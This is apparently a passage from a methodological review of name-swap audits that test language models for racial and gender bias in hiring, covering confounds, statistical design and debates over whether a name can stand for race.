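The Chilean study included rare surnames because elite surnames are often unusual, and models might confuse the two. All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare ones, so rarity cannot fully explain why models associate elite surnames with status. The evidence on whether rarity affects decisions is much weaker. Compared with candidates with no name, Qwen scored candidates with rare surnames 5.8 points lower, but it also scored those with common surnames 3.3 points lower and those with elite surnames 2.7 points lower. Abdullah X attributes this to the presence of any name.

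Rarity may also affect how a model processes a name. Models divide text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, and may split an uncommon name into several. If the Black names in an audit are split more often than the white ones, tokenization becomes another confound. Comparing names that have the same number of tokens and similar frequencies would help separate the effect of tokenization from that of race.

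A model may also associate a full name with a celebrity, or recognise Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal from the title of Bertrand and Mullainathan's paper. AgentFairBench uses all four names. Morla and colleagues repeated their analysis leaving out one name at a time, which can show whether a result depends on a single name. This check would not detect a model that recognised the whole list. An auditor would need new names to test for that.

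### Names compared with other cues

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether names lead to the same conclusions as other cues. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for advice about health, salaries and legal problems. The models did not make hiring decisions, although the salary questions asked how much someone should request for a new job.

Tonneau and colleagues signalled the user's race in their prompts in four ways: a first name, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with a user of that race, or a request rewritten in African American English. For each cue, they measured how much the answer to each question differed from the answer without a cue, then calculated how closely these differences matched between cues.

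The study used the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and sex from the lists of Tzioumis, of Rosenman and colleagues, and of Elder and Hayes. The lists shared few of these names, but the changes the names produced correlated at about 0.99 between lists. The changes produced by names and by explicit statements correlated at about 0.84. Dialect correlated least with the other cues, at about 0.49.

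The three lists could differ in how well they signal race and still produce changes with a correlation of 0.99. Most of the change seems to come from adding any name at all, and much less from race, since Black and white names also produced changes with a correlation of about 0.99.

The choice of cue could reverse a racial gap. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of them, at least one cue produced better outcomes for Black users and another produced worse ones, with margins of error that did not overlap. An auditor using only one cue would have reached a different conclusion about the gap's direction than the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases. Results based on names rarely differed from the majority, while those based on dialect did so in six of the nine combinations.

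Dialect has its own confounds, because it changes the wording of the request. One model, OLMo2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but it showed larger racial differences with this cue than the other two models did. It may have responded to the grammar or vocabulary without associating them with race. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers tested African American English against standard English rather than a dialect that signals a white speaker.

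### Reducing the confounds

Using more names prevents the peculiarities of a few from determining the result. Suppose an audit uses $m$ names for each of two groups and puts each name on $n$ applications. Let $\sigma_u$ be the standard deviation of the names' own effects within a group, and $\sigma_e$ that of the remaining noise in each decision. The variance of the estimated gap between the groups is then

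$$\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma_u^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}\right)$$

Adding applications reduces only the second term. If names in the same group typically differ by 2 percentage points ($\sigma_u=2$), an audit with five names per group has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, even with a million applications. With 50 names per group, that minimum falls to 0.4 points.

A statistical model with name-level random effects accounts for differences between names within the same group. It treats each name as a random draw from the names that could represent the group, and estimates from the data how much the names' effects vary ($\sigma_u$). An analysis that ignores these differences can report too small a margin of error when the result depends on a handful of names.

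Using more names does not remove a confound that all the names in a group share. If readers associate all 50 Black names with a lower class, the average will still include that association. An auditor can instead measure what each name suggests and choose Black and white names with similar class ratings. The 2023 database from Crabtree and colleagues provides ratings of perceived race, income, education and citizenship, and Johfre provides names that signal particular combinations of age, race and gender. Anyone auditing a language model should also test the names on that model.

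Matching names on class weakens the signal of race, because the Black names that suggest more education are also the ones that fewer people recognise as Black. Auditors who match on class also assume that a name's class associations are separate from the effect they want to measure, although some researchers consider those associations part of racial discrimination itself.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each, because an average could hide opposite effects. In a hiring audit, these might include a name, a college and membership of a student association. But Crabtree and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that photographs, recordings and differences in language may carry even more unintended information than names. Several cues are most useful when their confounds differ. If a name and a student association produce the same gap,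 the name's apparent age or familiarity is less likely to be the cause.

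## Whether a name can stand for race

Auditors usually describe the gap between white and Black names as an effect of race. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The auditor assigned the names at random, or submitted every application under both names, so a systematic difference in decisions is an effect of the name.
2. The reader took the name as a sign of the applicant's race.
3. The name changed no other belief that mattered to the decision.
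4. The difference in decisions is therefore an effect of race.

Randomly assigning names to applications lets an experiment test whether a name affects an employer's response, but it does not control what the employer thinks on reading "Jamal". Surveys can show what people infer from a name, but they cannot determine whether those inferences are confounds or part of what race is.

### Beliefs that change with the name

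Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call the condition in the third step "information equivalence". Two versions of a text meet it if every reader would form the same beliefs from either version about everything except the trait under study.

The condition matters because an auditor controls the name but not the race an employer perceives. In the earlier example of an employer that recognised only 60% of the Black names, dividing the measured gap of 1.8 points by 0.6 gives the 3-point effect of perceived race. This calculation works only if the name affects callbacks through perceived race alone. If the name also changes other relevant beliefs, both figures could be far from the effect of perceived race and could even have the wrong sign.

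Dafoe and colleagues expect most experiments of this kind to violate the condition, because people know which traits tend to go together. They told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and varied whether the text called it a democracy. Respondents who read "democracy" thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an American ally. Asking them to treat the case as abstract made little difference. Adding details about trade and alliances reduced these differences, but mainly in beliefs about those subjects.

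Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study in which people judged a welfare applicant called, for example, Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant as a worker narrowed the differences between the names in beliefs about work experience and criminal convictions. The name still affected whether people thought the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child. A résumé contains far more detail, but it rarely covers an applicant's childhood or family plans, and an employer may care about both.

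The most effective remedy was to describe an accident that determined the trait. In one version of the nuclear scenario, a president either survived an assassination attempt and the country remained a democracy, or died and the army took over. Respondents then had less reason to infer anything else from the type of government. Dafoe and colleagues could not think of a comparable accident for race, because nothing assigns a person's race independently of their background.

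In a correspondence experiment reported in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) sent 4,460 emails to US state legislators under twelve names, asking for help registering to vote. In a separate survey, 44.6% of raters thought Jamal Gaines was working class, compared with 11.6% for Ethan Miller. But only 20% thought Tyreke Brown was working class, close to the 16.9% for Nicholas Smith. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of raters who thought a name was working class, the legislators' reply rate was about 3 points lower.

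This is stronger evidence of a class effect than Bertrand and Mullainathan or Butler and Homola found, but it does not show that class explains a racial gap. In Landgrave and Weller's regressions, the difference in replies to Black names could easily be due to chance even before they controlled for class. Their measure of class also has only twelve values, one for each name, so a single unusual name could affect the result considerably. Legislators answering constituents may respond to class differently than employers do.

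### The constructivist objection

An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) traces a popular definition of discrimination to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who took it from an American court decision. Under this definition, an employer discriminates if it would have acted differently had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this comparison rests on a misunderstanding of race. On the constructivist view, which most social scientists accept, racial categories are products of history and social practice, including slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs. Race is therefore unlike freckles, which someone might dislike without attaching any wider meaning to them. If a researcher removes all the social differences and associations, only a skin colour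 or a name remains, and constructivists do not think race consists in either.

The objection also applies to credentials. If an auditor gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma, an employer may value it differently depending on who holds it, because segregation and neglect have made schools in Black neighbourhoods worse on average. Naming a mostly white school for both would create another difference, since a Black graduate of that school is more unusual than a white one. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present credentials.

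Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to the causal diagrams behind definitions such as counterfactual fairness. They argue that links such as the one between an applicant's sex and the university department the applicant chooses are part of what sex means in a society, so changing them would change the category itself. A diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats the two as separate things, which implies that a researcher could change the link between them without changing what "sex" means.

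In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe a dilemma for researchers who hold social class constant. If perceiving someone as Black includes beliefs about class, then holding class constant removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. A researcher might still hold it constant because they think class is a fair reason for treating people differently, but that is a moral judgment and they should defend it as one.

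Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that name-swap experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but her reason is that most people agree that Black and white applicants with these credentials ought to be treated alike. Without such agreement, the same design provides weaker evidence. If a man and a woman with identical résumés wear identical skirts, and the employer rejects only the man, people will disagree about whether this is discrimination, even though the applicants differed only in sex.

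The constructivist argument is persuasive against the claim that a name swap isolates race, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that a reader decided differently because of the name. The remaining dispute is over which of the reader's other beliefs an auditor should hold constant before calling the difference an effect of race.

### Two replies to the objection

Many statisticians hold that something can be a cause only if a researcher could, at least in principle, change it. This makes it hard to treat race as a cause, because nobody can change an applicant's race just before an interview, and by then race has already influenced the applicant's schooling, speech and work history. Kohler-Hausmann discusses James Greiner and Donald Rubin's solution to this problem.

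Greiner and Rubin study the decision-maker and treat that person's perception of the applicant's race as the cause. A researcher can influence this perception, and it occurs at a definite moment. Anything true of the applicant before that moment can be held constant, while conclusions the decision-maker draws afterwards may be effects of the perception. This suits most hiring audits, which aim to judge one employer's conduct, not the whole history behind an applicant's résumé.

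Kohler-Hausmann objects that the solution only moves the problem into the employer's mind. The solution assumes that an employer can imagine two applicants identical except for race, although race affects how the employer interprets everything else. This objection is strong against calling the result an effect of race alone, but weaker against the claim that perceiving an applicant as Black changed the decision, whatever that perception included.

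Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes names, dialect and neighbourhood. On their account, a researcher can vary one component at a time, and a name-swap experiment measures the effect of that component rather than of race as a whole. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the components may not work independently. A name might matter in a society with segregated neighbourhoods but hardly at all in one without them, so the separate effects may not add up to the effect of race as a whole.

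### Choosing which effect to estimate

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides share a mistaken assumption, namely that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Let $y(r,v)$ be the average decision on applications with race $r$ and other features $v$. The all-else-equal effect compares Black and white applicants over the same mix of features, $\rho(v)$:

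$$\sum_v \left[y(B,v)-y(W,v)\right]\rho(v)$$

The within-race effect gives each group its own typical mix, $q_B$ or $q_W$:

$$\sum_v y(B,v)\,q_B(v)-\sum_v y(W,v)\,q_W(v)$$

Randomly assigning applications to readers can support either estimate, as long as the applications include every combination of race and features the researcher needs. The researcher can then weight the combinations to match the chosen effect.

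Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing an experiment in which Hispanic adults rated a political candidate who spoke some Spanish and was described as white or Latino. The reanalysis takes its weights from US House candidates who advertised in Spanish.

| Candidate | Rating with an American accent | Rating with a native accent | Real candidates with a native accent |
|---|---|---|---|
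| White | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

When the accent was held constant, the candidate's ethnicity made almost no difference (an all-else-equal effect of −0.01). When each candidate had their group's usual accent, the Hispanic candidate averaged 0.60 and the white candidate 0.50, a within-race effect of 0.10. Respondents preferred the native Spanish accent regardless of the candidate's ethnicity. This counts as a preference for Hispanic candidates only if speaking native Spanish is part of being Hispanic.

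If one screener judges everyone who applies for a job, and the weights match the real applicants, the within-race effect equals the difference between the groups' selection rates, which demographic parity requires to be zero. It is therefore open to the same objection as demographic parity, that the groups may differ in relevant qualifications such as a licence.

Leavitt's answer is to measure a mixed effect, holding some features constant and letting others vary by group. Health care researchers do this when they compare patients with equal medical needs without adjusting for income. An employer's auditor might hold licences constant and let neighbourhoods vary. The auditor would then have to explain why a difference in licences justifies different treatment and a difference in neighbourhoods does not, the kind of moral judgment Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state openly.

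When a name is the only cue, the auditor cannot choose these weights, because readers infer the missing features themselves. Leavitt then estimates the combined effect of perceived race and any other beliefs that change with it. Dividing the gap by the share of readers whose perception of race changed, as in the example of 1.8 and 0.6, gives this combined effect under weaker conditions than information equivalence. The main condition is that readers who do not infer race from the name infer nothing else from it either. This can fail, since an employer might not recognise "Jamal" as a Black name but still associate it with poverty.

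### A screener that infers a poorer neighbourhood

Suppose a screener advances 60% of applicants it classifies as living in richer neighbourhoods and 40% of those it classifies as living in poorer ones, and race has no other influence on its decisions. When an application gives no address, the screener classifies 70% of applicants named Jamal and 20% of those named Greg as living in poorer neighbourhoods. Suppose also that 50% of real Black applicants and 20% of real white applicants live in poorer neighbourhoods.

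| Comparison | Black rate | White rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address | 46% | 56% | 10 |
| Same address under both names | equal | equal | 0 |
| Each group's real addresses | 50% | 56% | 6 |

Dafoe and colleagues would not take the 10-point gap as evidence of an effect of perceived race with beliefs about neighbourhood held constant. The second comparison shows that this effect is zero. An auditor who defined discrimination as this effect would find none in the screener, even though Jamal loses interviews because of his name.

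Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the answer depends on the order of the screener's inferences. The whole gap is an effect of perceived race if the screener first concludes that Jamal is Black and then infers a poorer neighbourhood, but not if the name suggests the neighbourhood directly. Leavitt points out that researchers cannot observe this order. For Sen and Wasow, neighbourhood is a component of race, and varying name and address separately would show that it is the component that matters here.

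Kohler-Hausmann would not treat the neighbourhood as a confound. An employer who infers from the name Jamal that an applicant lives in a poorer neighbourhood is relying on residential segregation, which is part of what race means in the United States. Whether acting on that inference is discrimination depends on whether an employer may fairly hold a neighbourhood against an applicant. Computer scientists face the same question when they label some causal paths from race to a decision as fair and remove the rest, a method that another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) discusses.

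Requiring an address on every application would remove the penalty for the name, so an applicant called Jamal from a rich neighbourhood would no longer be penalised for a wrong guess about where he lives. But the 6-point gap would remain. An employer who considers neighbourhood irrelevant to the job would have to stop the screener from using it, whether it comes from an address or is inferred from a name.

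### When the reader is a model

A language model makes the first step of the inference easier, because it can judge the same application under both names. Adding details also works better with a model. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* notes that people see an email sender's name before they open the message, so some may ignore it without seeing the details meant to correct their assumptions. A model normally receives the whole application before it answers, so an auditor can combine every name with every address and calculate all three gaps in the example. Implausible combinations remain a problem, because a model may respond to how odd an application is.

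The second step is harder to interpret when a model makes the decision. Greiner and Rubin's solution needs a decision-maker who perceives race, but a model might connect "Jamal" with poorer neighbourhoods because they appear together in its training text, without inferring race first. Researchers can at least examine and alter a model's internal calculations, so they can test the order of its inferences in a way they can't with a recruiter.

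Kohler-Hausmann's account depends less on whether the reader infers race from the name. A model that gives Jamal a lower score is using associations from a society in which race affects where people live, whether or not it represents race as a separate category. On this account, an auditor could call the result discrimination without showing that the model had identified Jamal as Black.

Even then, the finding is about names that people associate with a group. Gautam and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse how people identify themselves with how others perceive them, and argue that names can be better evidence of perception than of identity.

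## Job roles and employer names in the experiment

Both applications in a name-swap pair are for the same role, meaning the same job title, occupation, seniority and employer. The role therefore cannot by itself cause different decisions, but it can change how much a name matters, and even which name does better. An auditor who tests one role and reports "the effect of a Black name" assumes that other roles would give a similar result.

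Job role becomes a confound when researchers assign certain names mostly to certain roles. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), points out that Bertrand and Mullainathan used men's names almost exclusively for sales jobs. Their comparison of men and women therefore comes mainly from sales and provides little evidence about how employers treat men who apply for clerical work.

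### What changes with the role

A construction supervisor and a receptionist differ in who usually does the work, what it pays, how senior it is, how good an applicant must be and how many applicants pass. A senior role calls for a longer résumé, which leaves a reader less to guess from the name, but the role may also evoke a stronger stereotype about who holds such jobs. The experiment at 108 large American firms covered only entry-level vacancies, so its results cannot show which effect is larger.

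A name also changes fewer decisions in a role where nearly all applicants pass or nearly all fail. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one name lowers every score by a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of all applicants pass, the name changes the decision in about 40 of every 1,000 pairs. If 95% pass, it changes the decision in only about 11, although its effect on scores is the same.

### The Heckman–Siegelman problem

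In 1993, Heckman and Siegelman showed that the required standard can also reverse a gap. Suppose an employer cares about qualities that a résumé does not show, such as reliability. Two groups have the same average unseen quality, which we can set to 0, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The résumés are identical and the employer applies the same cut-off to everyone:

| Cut-off for unseen quality | Group A passing | Group B passing |
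|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16% | 31% |
| −1 | 84% | 69% |

Group B is more varied, so it has more unusually good applicants and more unusually bad ones. An auditor would find a 15-point gap in favour of group B with the high cut-off, which only unusually good applicants pass, and a 15-point gap in favour of group A with the low cut-off, which only unusually bad applicants fail.

Auditors unintentionally set this cut-off when they decide how strong the fictitious résumés should be. An applicant with a weak résumé needs high unseen quality to compensate, so using weak résumés has the same effect as a high cut-off. Researchers rarely know how their résumés compare with those of real applicants, so they cannot tell in which direction the result is biased.

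Neumark writes the chance of a callback for someone in group $g$ as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\beta X+\gamma_g-c}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

$X$ is the quality of the résumé, $\beta$ is the weight the employer gives it, $c$ is the hiring threshold and $\sigma_g$ is the spread of unseen quality within group $g$. $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The penalty $\gamma_g$ is zero for group A and negative for group B if the employer marks that group down. If all résumés are equally good, an auditor cannot tell a penalty from a difference in spread.

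Neumark's correction requires résumés of different quality. Suppose the employer in the example deducts 0.5 from everyone in group B, and the auditor sends weak résumés ($\beta X-c=-1$) and strong ones ($\beta X-c=0$):

| Résumé | Group A passing | Group B passing | Position of A on the bell curve | Position of B on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16% | 23% | −1 | −0.75 |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 0 | −0.25 |

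The better résumé moves group A by 1 but group B by only 0.5, so unseen quality must be twice as varied in group B. Multiplying group B's positions by 2 corrects for this and gives −1.5 and −0.5, each 0.5 below group A. This gap is the penalty against group B, although the weak résumés alone would suggest that the employer favours that group.

When Neumark applied this method to the Boston and Chicago data, the estimated penalty for Black names rose from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, depending on the sample and controls. The original estimate seemed to be too low because the spread was larger for Black applicants, although that difference in spread could easily be due to chance.

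Findings from other experiments were less robust. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), reanalysed ten experiments that had varied the applicants' quality. The housing experiments still showed discrimination, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. In Belgium, for example, an 8-point disadvantage for Turkish names became a 4-point advantage that could be due to chance. Some estimates lost significance because the method is imprecise. For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the estimated penalty stayed above 7 points, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8.

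The correction assumes that a better résumé raises an employer's opinion of both groups equally. If employers trust a Black applicant's credentials less, the correction will wrongly count that distrust as a wider spread. Neumark tests the assumption by checking whether the ratio of a qualification's effects in the two groups is the same for every qualification. The Boston and Chicago data pass this test, but they would also pass if employers discounted all of a Black applicant's credentials by the same fraction.

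Neumark treats the part of a gap that comes from unequal spread as an artefact of the researcher's choice of résumés, one that would not carry over to real applicants of varied quality. He knows of no legal writing that treats it as discrimination. But the employer in the first table still gave identical applications different chances because of the group they signalled, which fails the equal-treatment test. The correction is most useful for predicting whether the gap would persist in roles with a different standard.

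### Does the problem apply to a language model?

Neumark notes that an employer who sees only a résumé should always reach the same decision about it. To explain why callbacks vary, his method has to assume that employers differ from one another or make random guesses about what they cannot see. A model's only input is the text, so its decision does not depend on the applicant's unseen reliability, and the original problem has no direct counterpart for models.

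A similar reversal can still occur if a model gives less weight to qualifications under one set of names. Its scores for those names will be closer together, and the gap between the two sets may change sign as the cut-off moves. An auditor can check for this by scoring the same weak and strong résumés under both sets of names and comparing how much the scores rise. This is easier than Neumark's correction because scores, unlike callbacks, show the size of each difference. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", the auditor can test résumés of several standards and see whether the gap reverses.

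### Recommendations for 332,044 job advertisements

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested models on a far wider range of roles than any field experiment has covered. They gave six open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the titles and descriptions of 332,044 English-language advertisements from an Indian government job portal. For each advertisement, the models had to choose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. These labels avoid the class associations of names, but without résumés the models had little besides the advertisement to guide their choice.

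The share of advertisements for which a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Some of these shares mean little. Ministral's, for example, rose to 99.9% when the researchers reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms.". Llama-3.1 chose the woman 41% of the time in either order, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used it for most of their detailed analysis.

Llama-3.1's choices followed familiar gender patterns across occupations. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Across 23 broad occupational groups, the rate at which it chose the woman had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of advertisements in which employers explicitly asked for a woman. Only 1.9% of advertisements specified a man or a woman, and Llama-3.1 followed about nine in ten of these requests. The occupational pattern remained when the researchers excluded those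 advertisements.

To compare models fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half of the jobs. They then calculated what share of the women would have to change occupation to match the men's distribution across occupations. This share ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma. A model can therefore choose men and women equally often overall, but for different occupations.

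With the same adjustment, the jobs for which Granite and Llama-3.1 chose women paid about 9% less than those for which they chose men. For Ministral the difference was 57%, while Llama-3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Only 36% of the advertisements gave a salary, and the researchers left the salary field out of the prompt. Llama-3.1's unadjusted pay gap was 3%, and it disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state, so the model was probably responding to the kind of work rather than the pay.

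The wording of the advertisements also predicted Llama-3.1's choices. Its probability of choosing the woman was 7.6 points higher when an advertisement listed career counselling skills and 5.6 points higher for writing, but lower for programming, hardware and accounting. It associated empathy and flexible hours with women, and supervision and night shifts with men. Individual words explained about half of the variation in the probability of choosing the woman.

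### Changing the wording of an advertisement

Advertisements for care work mention empathy more often, so real advertisements cannot show whether the word or the occupation matters. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) therefore wrote their own advertisements for *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Six small models rated from 1 to 10 how well each job suited candidates who were identical except for a label giving their gender or race.

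Half of the 40 advertisements in the gender experiment used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive":

| Wording | Women's average score | Men's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Supportive | 7.53 | 7.11 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women in competitively worded advertisements, because women's scores differed significantly between the two kinds of wording and men's did not. But the larger gap between men and women favoured women, who scored 0.42 points above men in the other advertisements and 0.13 points below men in the competitively worded ones.

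The researchers also tested titles and descriptions separately. Descriptions alone produced nearly the same difference for women, while titles alone had no significant effect. However, the two sets described different jobs, such as regional directors in the competitive set and patient care coordinators in the supportive set. A description can reveal the occupation and seniority without the title, so this test does not fully isolate the effect of wording.

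Their experiment on race is better controlled because each pair of advertisements had the same title. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Black candidates scored 1.29 points higher than white candidates with the first version but only 0.09 points higher with the second. An auditor who used only the first version would have reached a very different conclusion about the same models and jobs than one who used only the second.

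### Adding a real company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that seem fair in a plain prompt stay fair when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They took up to 120 real information technology résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and asked the models to answer "yes" or "no" to interviewing each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The more realistic version added the company name Meta, three West Coast locations and a long passage about company culture from its careers page.

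The table averages their results over the four instructions. A positive gap favours Black names:

| Model | Selection rate, plain prompt | Selection rate, Meta prompt | Gap in points, plain prompt | Gap in points, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 |
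| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The gap reached 15 points with a single instruction. Gaps between men and women were mostly smaller and usually favoured women. GPT-4o already favoured women by about 4 points in the plain prompt and 6 points in the Meta prompt. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because Karvonen and Marks treated the four instructions as independent experiments although all four used the same résumés.

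The Meta prompt added several details at once, and no test added the company name alone. The result therefore cannot show whether the models reacted to something they had learned about Meta, to the locations or to the culture text. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the section of the text about diversity and accessibility, gaps of similar size remained in the three commercial models. That section was not necessary for the effect, although phrases such as "Serve everyone" were still in the prompt.

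Every model also selected fewer applicants with the Meta prompt, although the prompt contained no instruction to be selective. A stricter standard can reveal a preference that was hidden when most applicants were selected. But under the bell-curve assumption, a name effect of constant size would have raised Mistral's gap from about 2 points to only about 3.5 as its selection rate fell from 87% to 40%. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so the added text probably changed how the model responded to the names as well as how many applicants it selected.

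Karvonen and Marks also told models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. They tested this instruction only together with a company's details, so its effect without them is unknown. When models had to give a short reason before answering, the Meta details alone produced an average gap of almost zero for Gemini, 2.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.9 points for GPT-4o. Adding the instruction raised the gap to 7.4 points for Gemini and 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 4.6 for GPT-4o.

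The instruction raised the standard, but it also described "a highly competitive IT position at a top-tier tech company" with more than 200 applicants and 10 interview places, so the cutoff was closer to the top 5%. A model might have responded to the prestige of the job instead of the number of places. In one of these tests, GPT-4o selected only 6.3% of white applicants and 12.6% of Black applicants. Because both rates were low, a gap of about 6 points produced an impact ratio of 0.50.

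Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under this instruction, so Karvonen and Marks could not use it to measure a gap and substituted the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the number of interview places from 10 to 20. The model then selected 39% of applicants and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. The name changed its decision on 63 résumés, but its stated reasons never mentioned race or gender.

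The gaps also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir, and when the cue was a college affiliation instead of a name, so they do not depend on one company or one list of names. But all the applicants worked in information technology, the prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The experiments are good evidence that testing with a plain prompt can miss a gap, but they are not enough to predict its size for nurses, sales managers or newer models.

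### Real and invented employers

Unlike a field experiment, where the employer makes the decision, a test of a model includes the employer only as a name in the text. A gap in the results for the Meta prompt is therefore evidence about the model, not about how Meta hires. A real name is still the right choice for an auditor who wants to know how a model will behave when that company uses it, because the model may have learned about the company's workforce, reputation or past lawsuits and could also use that knowledge when screening real applicants.

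An invented employer gives the auditor more control. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota et al., 2026) used one fictional Japanese company for finance jobs and another for healthcare jobs. Five models scored 60 résumés under 12 pairs of male and female names. They scored each résumé for both a higher-status and a lower-status role in its sector.

| Role | Average advantage for female names, in standard deviations of the paired differences |
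|---|---|
| Finance manager | 0.21 |
| Secretary | 0.26 |
| Doctor | 0.22 |
| Nurse | 0.17 |

Female names had an advantage in all four roles, including the two that men dominate in Japan. This is evidence against the idea that models simply favour whichever sex usually does a job, though four roles are too few to show how the gap varies across the labour market. Each company appeared in only one sector, so the design cannot separate the effect of the employer from that of the sector.

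Invented employer names also carry associations. A model may infer the industry, size and prestige of a company called "Tokyo Capital" from the words alone, and it may take an unfamiliar name to mean a small firm. To test how much the model's prior knowledge of a company matters, an auditor can use the same job description with a real name, an invented name and no name. If a gap between candidate groups appears only with the real name, the model's knowledge of the company is the likely cause. If the gap appears in all three versions, the job description is a more likely cause.

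### Crossing names with roles and employers

The most informative design pairs names from every group with each of many roles and employers. Each role then appears equally often with Black and white names, so differences between roles cannot create a gap between the groups on their own. The auditor can also see for which roles and employers the gap grows, shrinks or reverses.

Suppose an audit uses $R$ roles, $E$ employers and $m$ names per group. Let $\tau_R$ and $\tau_E$ be the standard deviations of the true gap across roles and across employers, and $\sigma_u$ that of the names' own effects within a group. If these sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average gap cannot fall below

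$$\frac{\tau_R^2}{R}+\frac{\tau_E^2}{E}+\frac{2\sigma_u^2}{m}$$

however many résumés the auditor tests. Suppose the gap typically varies by 4 percentage points across roles and by 2 points across employers, close to the 1.9 points that Kline and colleagues found for race across large firms. If names in the same group also differ by 2 points, an audit with two roles, one employer and 50 names per group has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. With 20 roles and 20 employers, the minimum falls to 1.1 points. An auditor who wants to know only how a model treats applicants for one job at one company can ignore the first two terms, but should not apply the result to other jobs.

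Hoffstedde and colleagues used a statistical model with random effects for résumés, models and name pairs, which allows some résumés to score higher than others but assumes the same gender gap throughout. The analysis also needs random effects for the gap by role, employer and name, which would give a more accurate margin of error.

An audit can't sensibly combine every résumé, role and employer. Résumés have to suit the occupation, because a nurse's résumé sent to a bank would fail under any name. The auditor should also leave out unrealistic combinations, such as a hospital hiring oil-rig workers. Within each role, the résumés should range from weak to strong, with many near the borderline, so that the audit produces enough discordant pairs and the auditor can see whether the gap depends on the standard. If 20 roles and 20 employers all fit together, testing five résumés for each of the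 400 combinations, each under five Black and five white names drawn from the full lists, would require 20,000 queries, fewer than half the number Gao and colleagues sent to each model for their racial comparison.

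## Question format, candidate order and recognised tests

After choosing names, roles and résumés, an auditor must decide what to ask the model. The auditor can request a yes-or-no answer or a score for each application alone, or have the model compare applicants by choosing between two or ranking several. The same model may look biased in one format and neutral in another, for reasons that may have little to do with race or gender.

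### What each format can detect

A yes-or-no question detects a name's effect only when it moves an application across the model's threshold. If a model advances everyone it would score above 70, and changing the name lowers a résumé's score from 85 to 80, the applicant advances under either name. Asking the model for a score would show the 5-point penalty.

Roy and colleagues compared question formats in the first of their two experiments. They wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, producing 210 résumés in total. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times. When three qualifications changed, scores out of 100 reflected the difference most often, followed by grades from 1 to 5 and then yes-or-no decisions. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when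 three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added, but the model shortlisted every version every time.

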